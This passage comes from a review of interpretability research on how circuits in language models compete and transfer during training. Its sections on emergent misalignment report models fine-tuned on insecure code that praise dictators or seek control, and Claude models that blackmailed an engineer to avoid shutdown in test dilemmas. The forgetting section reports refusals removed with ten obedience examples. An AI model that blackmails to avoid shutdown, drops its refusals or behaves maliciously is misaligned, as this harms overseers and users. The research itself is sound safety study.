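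The networks eventually settled on a mixture of the two, which Singh and colleagues call *context-constrained in-weights learning* (CIWL). A network using CIWL has memorised which label belongs to each class, but can give that label only if it appears somewhere in the sequence. The researchers told the strategies apart by changing the labels. In these examples, class X has label 24 in training and class Y has label 25:

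| Sequence | In-context learning answers | CIWL answers |
|---|---|---|
| X 24, Y 25, X? (as in training) | 24 | 24 |
| X 0, Y 1, X? (new labels) | 0 | A guess |
| V 24, W 30, X? (right label, wrong image) | A guess | 24 |
| X 25, Y 24, X? (swapped labels) | 25 | 24 |

In-context learning dominated early in training. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network could use both strategies, but when labels were swapped, its answers gradually shifted from in-context learning to the other strategy. In-context learning then faded. By the end, when the right label appeared beside the wrong image, the network chose that label 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels.

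The two strategies share the second layer, whose heads attend to one of the labels and copy it to the output, but they differ in the first. For in-context learning, first-layer heads copy information from each image to the label after it, so that second-layer heads can attend to the label whose image matches. For CIWL, the same first-layer heads make each label attend to itself.

Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping weights between checkpoints. After the initial phase of training, replacing a checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training made little difference, so changes in that layer did not cause the switch in strategy. But when they kept the first layer as it was at one checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing from that point on.

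Because the two strategies share a layer, one can also help the other form. When the researchers randomised the labels in every sequence, only in-context learning could work, and a new network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up using CIWL. In-context learning might have shaped that layer earlier in training, so they repeated the test with networks trained only on sequences that CIWL could solve. These networks' second layers helped only if taken after about 10–32 million sequences. Once CIWL had fully formed, in-context learning did not emerge even when the researchers switched to data that allowed both.

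Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". It complicates any comparison of a model before and after training, because a circuit that displaces another may first have helped it form.

The first layer provides good evidence that the strategies compete. Its heads have limited attention to divide between the previous image and the label itself, as in the toy model with a shared head. A further experiment suggests that the harm is mainly to in-context learning. When the researchers stopped first-layer heads from attending to the previous image, in-context learning never appeared, but CIWL developed on nearly the same schedule. A direct test of whether CIWL's growth causes in-context learning to decline would be to stop those heads from attending to the labels themselves and check whether in-context learning then lasts.

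### A minimal model and a change to the data

Singh and colleagues also built a mathematical model of these dynamics. With letters changed to avoid confusion with the toy model above, its loss is

$$L = \left(\lVert u^*\otimes r^*\otimes s^* - u\otimes r\otimes s\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert v^*\otimes r^*\otimes s^* - v\otimes r\otimes s\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert u\otimes v\rVert^2$$

The vector $u$ stands for the part that only in-context learning uses, $v$ for the part that only CIWL uses, and $r$ and $s$ for the shared parts. Stars mark the correct values. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the others, so a strategy works only when all its parts are correct.

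The first factor in the loss is the error of in-context learning plus a constant $\mu$, and the second is the error of CIWL. Perfecting CIWL always brings the product of these factors to zero, but perfecting in-context learning does so only if $\mu$ is zero. The last term penalises a network for having both $u$ and $v$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this competition. In the simulations, $v$ had 160 entries and the other vectors 20 each, which made CIWL slower to learn.

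With $\mu$ and $\alpha$ both at 0.1, in-context learning formed first and then disappeared as CIWL took over. This doesn't prove that real networks contain competition, because the researchers built it into the model through the $\alpha$ term. The model also produced an effect they had not looked for, in which CIWL briefly got worse as in-context learning neared completion. They then found a similar dip in the real transformer's loss.

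With $\mu$ at zero, the model kept in-context learning, the faster strategy. Singh and colleagues therefore looked for training data that would remove CIWL's long-run advantage. In the original data, the matching image is usually a different drawing of the same character, which makes in-context matching harder. When they made the two images identical, in-context learning emerged and lasted. The same change preserved it in a 12-layer transformer with MLP layers, but there in-context learning had not completely faded under the original data either, so the contrast is smaller.

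This experiment shows that long training did not make the decline inevitable. It is weaker evidence that CIWL caused the decline, because identical images also make in-context learning work better. Using them changes how useful the two strategies are relative to each other, whereas the blocking experiment proposed above would not change the data.

### Races between algorithms

In-context learning can also fade in a transformer trained on sequences of symbols. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers from scratch on sequences from Markov chains, in which the current symbol determines the probability of each possible next symbol. They varied the number of chains in the training data from 4 to 2,048.

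A network can predict the next symbol by working out which training chain produced the sequence and retrieving its memorised rule, or by inferring the probabilities from the sequence alone. Either approach can rely on counts of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs, which gives four algorithms. The researchers described the network's predictions as a weighted average of theirs:

$$p_{\text{model}} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k\, p_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k = 1$$

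The fit was almost perfect. With 64 chains, the network came to rely on inference from pairs, which also works on new chains. After about 1,000 training steps, weight slowly moved to retrieval by pairs, which predicts the training chains better but new chains worse. Weights fitted only on the training chains predicted the rise and later fall in performance on new chains.

These weights can't show that one circuit's growth weakened another. Because they must sum to one, an increase in any weight lowers the total of the others, even if the circuits never affect each other. The weights also describe the model's outputs, not its components. The researchers did find some internal evidence for the change, since they could reconstruct the training chains from MLP neurons after the model returned to retrieval, but not during the inference phase.

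Learning speed seems to matter more than space in the network when the algorithms compete. When Park, Lubana and colleagues made the vectors four times longer, inference from pairs appeared only with at least 16 times as many chains. They suggest that larger networks memorise faster. If the algorithms had been competing for scarce space, a larger network should have made it easier to keep both.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) tested the role of speed directly on the same kind of task. Their networks tended to memorise when there were fewer than about 94 chains and to develop a general circuit based on pairs when there were more. Near that number, networks that differed only in their starting weights either memorised or developed the general circuit, with few cases in between.

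Gibson and colleagues explain this by treating the model's prediction as a mixture of two circuits' predictions, $\theta p_1 + (1-\theta)p_2$. Training shifts weight towards the circuit that currently predicts better, and each circuit learns in proportion to its weight. A small early lead for one circuit can therefore leave the other with too little training signal to form, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

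To test this, they slowed learning in the part of the first attention layer that the general circuit needs, without changing the architecture or the data. That circuit then needed roughly twice as many chains to form. In another test, they sped up memorisation by giving an MLP layer the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence, and the general circuit needed about ten times as many chains. This is strong causal evidence for a race between circuits. But the losing circuit never forms, so the tests do not show an established circuit losing strength.

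### A stored fact against a statement in the prompt

Ortu and colleagues studied two mechanisms that models had already learned, without changing the models' weights. Given a prompt of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", a model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from its weights. GPT-2 small favoured the copied answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

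Two attention heads accounted for about 70% of all the contributions against copying the false answer. Surprisingly, they attend to "Google" and lower its logit, but do little to raise the logit of "Apple". Multiplying these heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of prompts on which the true answer won from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%.

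The intervention shows that particular heads causally oppose copying within a single run of the model. Fine-tuning could therefore make the model favor a stored fact just by strengthening these heads, without any growth in the circuit that recalls the fact. A researcher who measured only the answers could mistake this for stronger recall.

These results depend on the model and the prompts. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in the same two models. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, changing the heads identified as most influential raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the answer depends on more heads in the larger model, or the method failed to find the right ones.

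In GPT-2, the intervention made the true answer more likely than the false one mainly for technology and cars, where the subject often contains the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". For most other topics, the false answer usually remained more likely. Dotsinski and colleagues also caution against extending their conclusions to fine-tuned models.

### Evidence from fine-tuned models

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison in fine-tuned models. It compares three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a similar conflict between a stored fact and a false statement in the prompt. In each model, it identifies *context heads*, which favour the answer in the prompt, and *memory heads*, which favour the stored one. The heads that mattered were largely the same before and after tuning, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.60–0.82.

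When the false statement was a single short sentence, the tuned models followed it much less often. The table shows how often each model did so, and how many percentage points that rate changed when the researchers replaced the output of five context heads or five memory heads with its average:

| Model | Followed the false statement (base → tuned) | Effect of removing context heads (base → tuned) | Effect of removing memory heads (base → tuned) |
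|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | −31 → −10 | +8 → +4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | −41 → −12 | +20 → +15 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | −83 → −34 | +10 → +25 |

Removing random heads from the same half of the network changed the rate by 3 points or less on average, so both groups of heads affect the answers. Both mechanisms therefore exist in the base models.

The evidence that memory heads gained influence and context heads lost it is much weaker. The effect of removing memory heads grew only in Gemma, and base Gemma already followed the false statement 87% of the time, so removing them could raise that rate by at most 13 points. The effect of removing context heads shrank in all three models, but the tuned models followed the prompt less often even before any heads were removed. As a share of the starting rate, removing context heads cut prompt-following by 46%,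 64% and 95% in the base models and by 38%, 55% and 92% in the tuned ones. On that measure, the context heads lost little of their importance. Measuring each group's contribution to the logits would be more informative than either the absolute or the relative change in prompt-following.

The change also almost disappeared when a longer passage supported the false statement. The tuned models then gave the false answer 88–99% of the time, compared with 98–100% for the base models. Tuning may have changed how models respond to short, unsupported claims without much effect on their general ability to use the prompt. But the longer passages repeat the false answer several times, so even weakened context heads might have been enough to produce it.

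Comparing two finished models also cannot show what happened during tuning. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama, Mistral and Pythia models through instruction tuning on three datasets. The models' reliance on the prompt first rose and then fell. The paper attributes this to the mix of training examples. Some require information from the prompt, and these have the highest loss at first, so they dominate early training. Once the model handles them well, most of the remaining training signal comes from examples where the prompt repeats what the model already knows. The model can then lower its loss further by using stored knowledge.

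This is a plausible account of how fine-tuning could shift the balance between two mechanisms, but its formal version covers only a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. The balance could shift even without the context mechanism weakening, if the contribution of stored knowledge grew faster.

Another explanation doesn't require either mechanism to harm the other. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on context supplied by the user, and proposes that models learn from such data to give less weight to the user's tokens. That bias would reduce reliance on the prompt even if stored knowledge contributed no more than before.

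Competition between circuits remains a hypothesis about fine-tuning. The evidence from tuned models shows that two opposing mechanisms exist and that the balance between their answers changes, but not that one weakened because the other grew. Researchers could test this directly on the models that Pandere and colleagues studied by repeating the instruction tuning of a base model with its memory heads frozen, and again with an equal number of random heads frozen. If the memory heads' growth weakens the context heads, the context heads' logit contribution should fall less in the first run than in the second.

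## What the mechanisms predict about transfer between tasks

Suppose a model takes one small training step on task A. The step changes the weights by $-\eta\, g^A$, where $g^A$ is the gradient of A's loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the loss on another task B changes by

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta \sum_c g^A_c \cdot g^B_c$$

The sum runs over the model's components, and $g_c$ is the gradient for component $c$'s weights. A component that only one task uses adds nothing to the sum, because the other task's gradient is zero there. Updating a shared component lowers B's loss if the two tasks' gradients for it point in the same direction, and raises it if they point in opposite directions.

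The formula explains the earlier predictions. Strengthening a shared component should help every task that benefits from more of its output. A new circuit should have little effect on most other tasks, because their gradients on its connections are close to zero. A wrapper should fail where its cue is absent, as in letter counting. The formula covers only a single step, so it becomes less reliable as training moves the weights further.

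### Circuit overlap as a forecast

In the formula, the overlap between two tasks' circuits limits how much one task can affect the other, but it doesn't indicate whether the effect is good or bad. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, using two datasets for each task. They used edge attribution patching to find the components responsible for each task, then compared 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks.

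Training on one task generally lowered performance on the other, and the drop was larger when the tasks shared more components. Freezing the shared components during training restored part of the lost performance. Tasks that need similar outputs might still help each other through shared components, and the results from these pairs don't rule that out.

Overlap also depends on what researchers count. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, any two task circuits found with EAP-IG in the Gemma-2 models had a Jaccard similarity of 0.62 to 1.00 when the researchers counted whole components. When they counted neurons, the overlap was at most 0.19 in every model, except between two closely related science tests. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) reports a median overlap of 0.11 for edges. Tasks about linguistic form, such as grammar, overlapped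 no more with each other than with other kinds of task.

Two circuits that overlap little may still perform the same function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared subject–verb agreement circuits found with different sets of prompts. The circuits differed in structure, but edges found only in one set's circuit worked on the other sets 94–99% as well as the edges that all the circuits shared. Predicting transfer therefore requires measuring more than overlap, including at least whether training on the two tasks changes the shared parts in the same direction.

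### Training only the circuit

If transfer runs through a shared circuit, training that circuit alone should be enough. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, using sentiment classification in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model can already classify Indonesian text, and they wanted it to do the same in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau, four languages of Indonesia with little labelled data.

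They first looked for the Indonesian circuit. For each head, they subtracted its average output over a balanced set of texts from its output on a given text, and measured how far the difference pushed the model towards the right label. They worked backwards from the output and dropped the heads with the lowest scores, which left about 63 of the model's 512 heads. Removing these heads cut Indonesian accuracy by 53% of its original value, while removing random heads outside the circuit cut it by 14%.

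The researchers then trained only the circuit's heads and the normalisation layers, about 2.4% of the weights, on 25 to 100 examples in one target language. For comparison, they trained equal numbers of heads outside the circuit. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

| Where training changed the model | Target languages | Indonesian sentiment | Emotions | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (before training) | 49.8 | 73.5 | 41.3 | 51.3 |
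| Circuit heads | 54.4 | 69.5 | 40.2 | 69.3 |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6 | 70.3 | 36.1 | 64.3 |
| Heads that push towards wrong labels | 53.2 | 69.7 | 32.9 | 69.2 |
| Heads with almost no effect | 50.5 | 65.5 | 39.4 | 58.7 |
| All weights | 55.3 | 62.4 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| LoRA | 50.3 | 73.0 | 41.1 | 48.5 |

Training the circuit gave nearly the same accuracy in the target languages as training all the weights, with far less damage to other tasks. But training random heads outside the circuit worked almost as well, and preserved slightly more of the Indonesian skill. In the three-billion-weight version of the model, training either the circuit heads or the random heads raised accuracy in the target languages from 30.1% to 58.7%. Removing those random heads cut Indonesian accuracy by 4%, while removing the circuit cut it by 54%.

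Transfer may not have to happen in the circuit that the model uses for the old task. Removing a head shows whether the old task depends on it, but not whether the model has to learn the new task there. Training can also make the new task rely on a head that the old task hardly used.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because the recruited heads may feed into the frozen circuit, in which case the improvement still passes through it. Researchers could test this by training heads outside the circuit and then removing the circuit. Accuracy in the target languages should drop sharply if the recruited heads depend on the circuit, but not if they bypass it.

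Nur'aini and colleagues titled the first version of their paper *Mechanisms are Transferable*. The revised version argues instead that training the circuit gives a more controlled result. Results from the smaller model support this, since training the circuit preserved more accuracy on emotions and topics than training random heads did. In the larger model, training random heads did slightly better on topics (70.3% against 68.5%).

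A stronger sentiment circuit does not easily explain two other results. Accuracy on Indonesian sentiment fell by four points in the smaller model, although the task relies on the heads that training changed, but rose from 56% to 77% in the larger model. The smaller model also became 18 points more accurate at classifying topics, although it was trained on sentiment data. It may have learned to answer with one of the listed labels, which would help with any classification task.

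Other multilingual experiments fit the idea that shared components matter most. *Bridging the Language Gap* traces errors on multi-step factual questions to a shared set of attention heads, which fail to route information to stored knowledge in languages with less training data. Fine-tuning only these heads improved the answers, and the improvement transferred between languages. Mondal, Sen and colleagues, in *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, instead fine-tuned neurons tied to particular languages and found no such benefit. Given the result with random heads, though, a gain from training chosen heads is not enough to show that the choice mattered.

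### From insecure code to broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a case of transfer between tasks with no obvious component in common. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws, which the requests had not asked for. The fine-tuned model then gave some malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. This effect, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly across many subjects, is called *emergent misalignment*.

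How often the models give misaligned answers depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises two controls from the same study, in which neither secure code nor insecure code requested for teaching purposes had the same effect. Insecure code was therefore not enough on its own, and the apparent intent behind it seemed to matter.

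Strengthening a component could explain this if the model uses that component both to write insecure code and to praise dictators. Researchers have since looked for such a component.

### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It resembles the crosscoder described earlier but is trained on one model's activations. Their dictionary had 2.1 million directions, called *latents*.

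They ran both models on 44 questions and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then added each of the top 1,000 to the original model's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving the answers coherent. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

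Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character in pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice amplifies a malicious character, because this makes such outputs more likely and so lowers the training loss. The same character also affects answers on other subjects. On this account, emergent misalignment results from the ordinary strengthening of a component that affects unexpectedly many tasks.

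The account has held up in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar latents in four open models, and adding a single one produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. A search of a million web documents for text linked to these latents retrieved stories about villains and domination.

The latents are only a partial explanation, though. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. No single latent had an effect that matched any of these patterns.

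### A shared direction and shared heads

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a simpler common factor in Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice and subtracted its average activation on good answers from its average on misaligned ones. When they added the resulting direction to the original chat model's activations, up to 50% of its answers were misaligned. Removing such directions from every layer of a fine-tuned model cut its rate of misaligned answers from 11.25% to zero.

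Removing a direction found in the medical model also cut the rate of misaligned answers in a model trained to recommend dangerous sports, from 20.2% to 4.5%. So the two models share at least part of what makes them misaligned. But the smallest LoRA update that caused emergent misalignment wrote a vector almost at right angles to this direction (cosine similarity 0.04). Their effects later in the network were more similar (0.42), so different changes may lead to much the same result.

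Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads involved. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three kinds of bad advice and ranked 368 heads in each model by how far they moved the base model towards that model's misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the base model's outputs had a large effect:

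| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | With five selected heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Dangerous sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir replaced one model's outputs at these heads with another's, which reproduced 59–119% of the heads' original effect on which answer the model preferred. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap alone, because it tests what the heads do. But the test used only nine prompts, and all three datasets consist of bad advice.

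Shared heads do not explain why training produces a broad change when a narrow one would fit the data. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, showed that a model can learn to give only the kind of bad advice in its training data if training includes a KL divergence penalty. Without the penalty, training produces the broad solution because that solution reaches a lower loss, is more stable and has a larger effect for a change of the same size.

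### Removing the shared component during training

All the latents, directions and heads above came from comparisons with models that were already misaligned. Nadaf looked for a shared component before any fine-tuning on bad data. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same text twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the text was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description. He repeated this for four subjects, including code, and the four resulting sets of directions overlapped far more than expected by chance.

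Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 0.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5% when he removed random directions. Adding the directions to the original model, without any training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These are strong causal tests because Nadaf had fixed the directions in advance.

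However, the model with the directions removed also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. We would expect this if the narrow fault and the broad misalignment rely on one component, but also if the intervention prevents the model from playing any bad character. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so a fine-tuned model may have other ways to produce it.

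### Disputes over the shared mechanism

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the shared direction is less general than researchers have claimed. They fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on several datasets and compared the resulting directions. The directions for bad medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

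Changing only the format of the data, by rewriting bad advice as code or insecure code as advice, also lowered the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. Much of the agreement between earlier fine-tunes may therefore come from their common advice format. This is a serious problem for the idea of one universal direction, but less of one for persona features, since OpenAI's study had already found that different datasets activate different mixtures of them.

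*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable the effect is. Its models at first returned to good behaviour after a few good examples, but this depended largely on the length of the responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Superficial differences between datasets might also explain part of the fast recovery OpenAI reported, in which 35 training steps on secure code cut misalignment to 0.1% and 35 steps on correct health advice cut it to 0.5%.

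Nadaf also failed to reproduce the result of Betley and colleagues' best-known control in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, while those trained on the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. The effect of apparent intent may therefore depend on the model.

### Good advice that carried over

Developers would like the opposite kind of transfer, in which a small amount of good data improves behaviour everywhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe an example from Anthropic. Some of its older Claude models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests:

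| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives an opinion, which is very different from the situation in the tests. Training on this data still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data modelled on the tests. Training on test-like dilemmas also did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's audit.

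The direct training looks like a wrapper, because it changed behaviour where the familiar cues were present and did little elsewhere. Training on the advice data seems more likely to have strengthened something that many situations share, such as a character or a way of reasoning. But Kutasov and colleagues measured only behaviour, and they say they lack complete mechanistic explanations for several of their findings. Nobody has shown that the advice data amplified a persona feature, or that the test-like data left it unchanged.

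The quality of the answers may explain part of the difference. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as before training. So the subject of the data was not enough on its own to produce transfer. A fairer comparison would be to rewrite the answers to the test-like dilemmas in the same way and then repeat the audits.

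### What researchers could forecast before training

Soligo and colleagues report that, in a survey registered before the results were known, experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. The persona account and the explanation that the broad solution is more stable both came later.

Some forecasts use only the base model. Li, Dai and colleagues used the base model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test questions was from the average of the fine-tuning prompts. After training, questions closer to that average drew more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, using the best layer for each combination, so a forecast for a single question would be less accurate.

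This method predicts where misalignment will appear if the data cause it, but not whether they will, because good medical advice could lie just as close to the same questions. Anthropic's results are another reason for caution, since data that looked much less like the tests worked far more efficiently. However, data that look different from the tests to a human reader may still be close to them inside the model, and Kutasov and colleagues did not measure that distance.

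Nadaf's forecast applies the formula at the start of this section almost directly. He computed the first training step and multiplied it by the gradient of the model's preference for misaligned answers. Across questions, the result correlated at 0.77–0.80 with how much that preference changed over the next 375 steps. But the forecast mostly identified questions on which any fine-tuning would shift the preference. A first step on harmless conversation pointed towards misaligned answers slightly more than a first step on insecure code did.

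Persona latents may do better at telling harmful data from harmless data, but only after some training. In OpenAI's experiments, the toxic persona latent became noticeably more active when 5% of the data were bad, although behavioural tests still found no misalignment. A developer could train briefly on a new dataset and check the latent before starting a full run. OpenAI found the latent by studying models already known to be misaligned, so this check may miss kinds of harmful transfer that nobody has seen yet.

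A fair comparison of these forecasts would require the same models, data and tests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that each rival account of emergent misalignment is based on a different set-up, and offers a benchmark that pairs every harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. Before training models on those pairs, researchers could publish a forecast from each account, including which of the benchmark's eight kinds of misbehaviour should increase.

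## Forgetting in which the knowledge is still stored

Loss of access means that a fine-tuned model fails on a question even though its weights still hold the answer. Nobody can look up a fact directly in the weights, so to show loss of access, researchers must get the model to give the old answer without teaching it that answer again.

### A wrong inference about the task

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes an explanation for this kind of forgetting. According to the summary in *Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model implicitly infers from the prompt which task to do, and fine-tuning shifts that inference towards the tasks in the new data. This suppresses abilities from pretraining, but a different prompt can recover them.

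The idea is easiest to see if we write the model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a mixture over possible tasks $T$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_T P(T \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, T)$$

Suppose the correct response to the prompt "big:" could be either the opposite of "big" or its Spanish translation. The base model assigns a probability of 80% to the opposite task and, given that task, a probability of 90% to "small", so it answers "small" 72% of the time. Fine-tuning on translation might cut the probability of the opposite task to 10%. The model would then answer "small" only 9% of the time, although it is as good at opposites as before. The prompt "The opposite of big is" might raise the probability of the opposite task to 95%, and the probability of "small" would rise to about 86%.

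### What each test can prove

Rewording a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so if the new prompt brings back a fact that it does not contain, the model must have still stored that fact. Bringing back a skill this way is weaker evidence that the model had stored it, because examples in the prompt can teach a simple task.

Chen and colleagues applied this test to Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning it on multiple-choice medical questions. Its score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz with open answers, fell from 65% to 44%, while its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam hardly changed. They then retested the tuned model on 300 quiz questions that it had got wrong and the base model had got right. With four examples in the prompt, it got 90% of them right. But in 77% of the 300 cases, the tuned model's earlier answer had failed only because it was too long or in the wrong format for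 the strict scoring rule. Much of the improvement therefore came from correcting the form of the answers rather than from helping the model reach facts it had trouble retrieving.

If a new prompt fails to recover the answer, the model has not necessarily lost the information, but the information is not necessarily intact either (*Sleeping Secrets*, 2026).

Retraining on a few old examples changes the weights. So, as with reverse fine-tuning, it is a convincing test of whether the knowledge is still stored only if the model could not have learned the missing answers from those examples. For instance, a model cannot learn one person's birthday from other people's birthdays.

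If an intervention on activations or weights restores the old answer without retraining, the rest of the network still had what it needed to produce that answer, provided the intervention didn't supply the answer itself. A function vector averaged over many questions meets this condition because it specifies a task but not the answer to any one question.

A linear probe gives the weakest evidence that a model can access stored knowledge, because it can find information that the model never uses. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) distinguishes *shallow forgetting*, a drop in the accuracy of a network's own outputs, from *deep forgetting*, a drop in the accuracy of a new probe trained on its internal representations. In image classifiers trained on several tasks in sequence, shallow forgetting was usually much larger than deep forgetting, and pretrained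 networks showed almost no deep forgetting.

### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, studied cases in which a small amount of retraining reverses a large loss in performance. Llama-2-7B-Chat at first refused every harmful request in their test. Training it on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent cut its refusal rate to 0%, and then training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals raised the rate to about 99%. This recovery is weak evidence that the original safety training had survived, because ten refusals might be enough to teach the model to refuse from scratch.

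Their main experiment rules out relearning. They invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and an employer, and trained a network from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of them. They then trained it to answer questions about people from this group, and finally about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of the 62,500 steps in this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

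To test what knowledge the network still stored, Zheng and colleagues retrained checkpoints from this last stage for one pass on half of the old questions. They then tested each checkpoint on the other half, whose answers were not in the retraining data. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final one. These figures count only fully correct answers, whereas the earlier 10% required only a correct first token, so the recovery was larger than the figures suggest.

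Zheng and colleagues explain the drop as a loss of *task alignment*, the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. They write performance as the sum of alignment and knowledge, but they infer alignment from what retraining restores, so the sum is more a definition than an explanation. There is separate evidence in the weights. The first 150 steps changed them in nearly the same directions as training on the old questions had, which fits the idea that these steps undid that training. Later steps changed the weights in very different directions, particularly in the lowest layers.

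The researchers therefore tried freezing the lowest layers and the input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer). After training on the new people, accuracy on the old questions was 11% with ordinary fine-tuning and 44% with seven layers frozen and early stopping. Mixing in 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. With freezing, the model still got more than half of the old questions wrong, even though the retraining test had shown that the network could keep nearly all of the old answers stored through the same training.

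### Function vectors that drift and return

Jiang and colleagues made wrong inferences about the task measurable inside a model by replacing the task $T$ in the equation above with a function vector. A model can forget because the prompt no longer produces the right vector, which changes $P(T \mid x)$, or because the vector no longer leads to the right answers, which changes $P(y \mid x, T)$. They attribute most forgetting to the change in $P(T \mid x)$.

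They trained four chat models with LoRA on sequences of five tasks, with about 1,000 examples per task. One sequence contained only classification, mainly judging the sentiment of reviews. Another contained only writing, mainly summaries, and a third mixed both kinds. Four tests measured what happened to general abilities: choosing a plausible ending for a passage (HellaSwag), answering common-sense questions, following instructions and counting objects. The table gives average scores, first without examples in the prompt and then with five:

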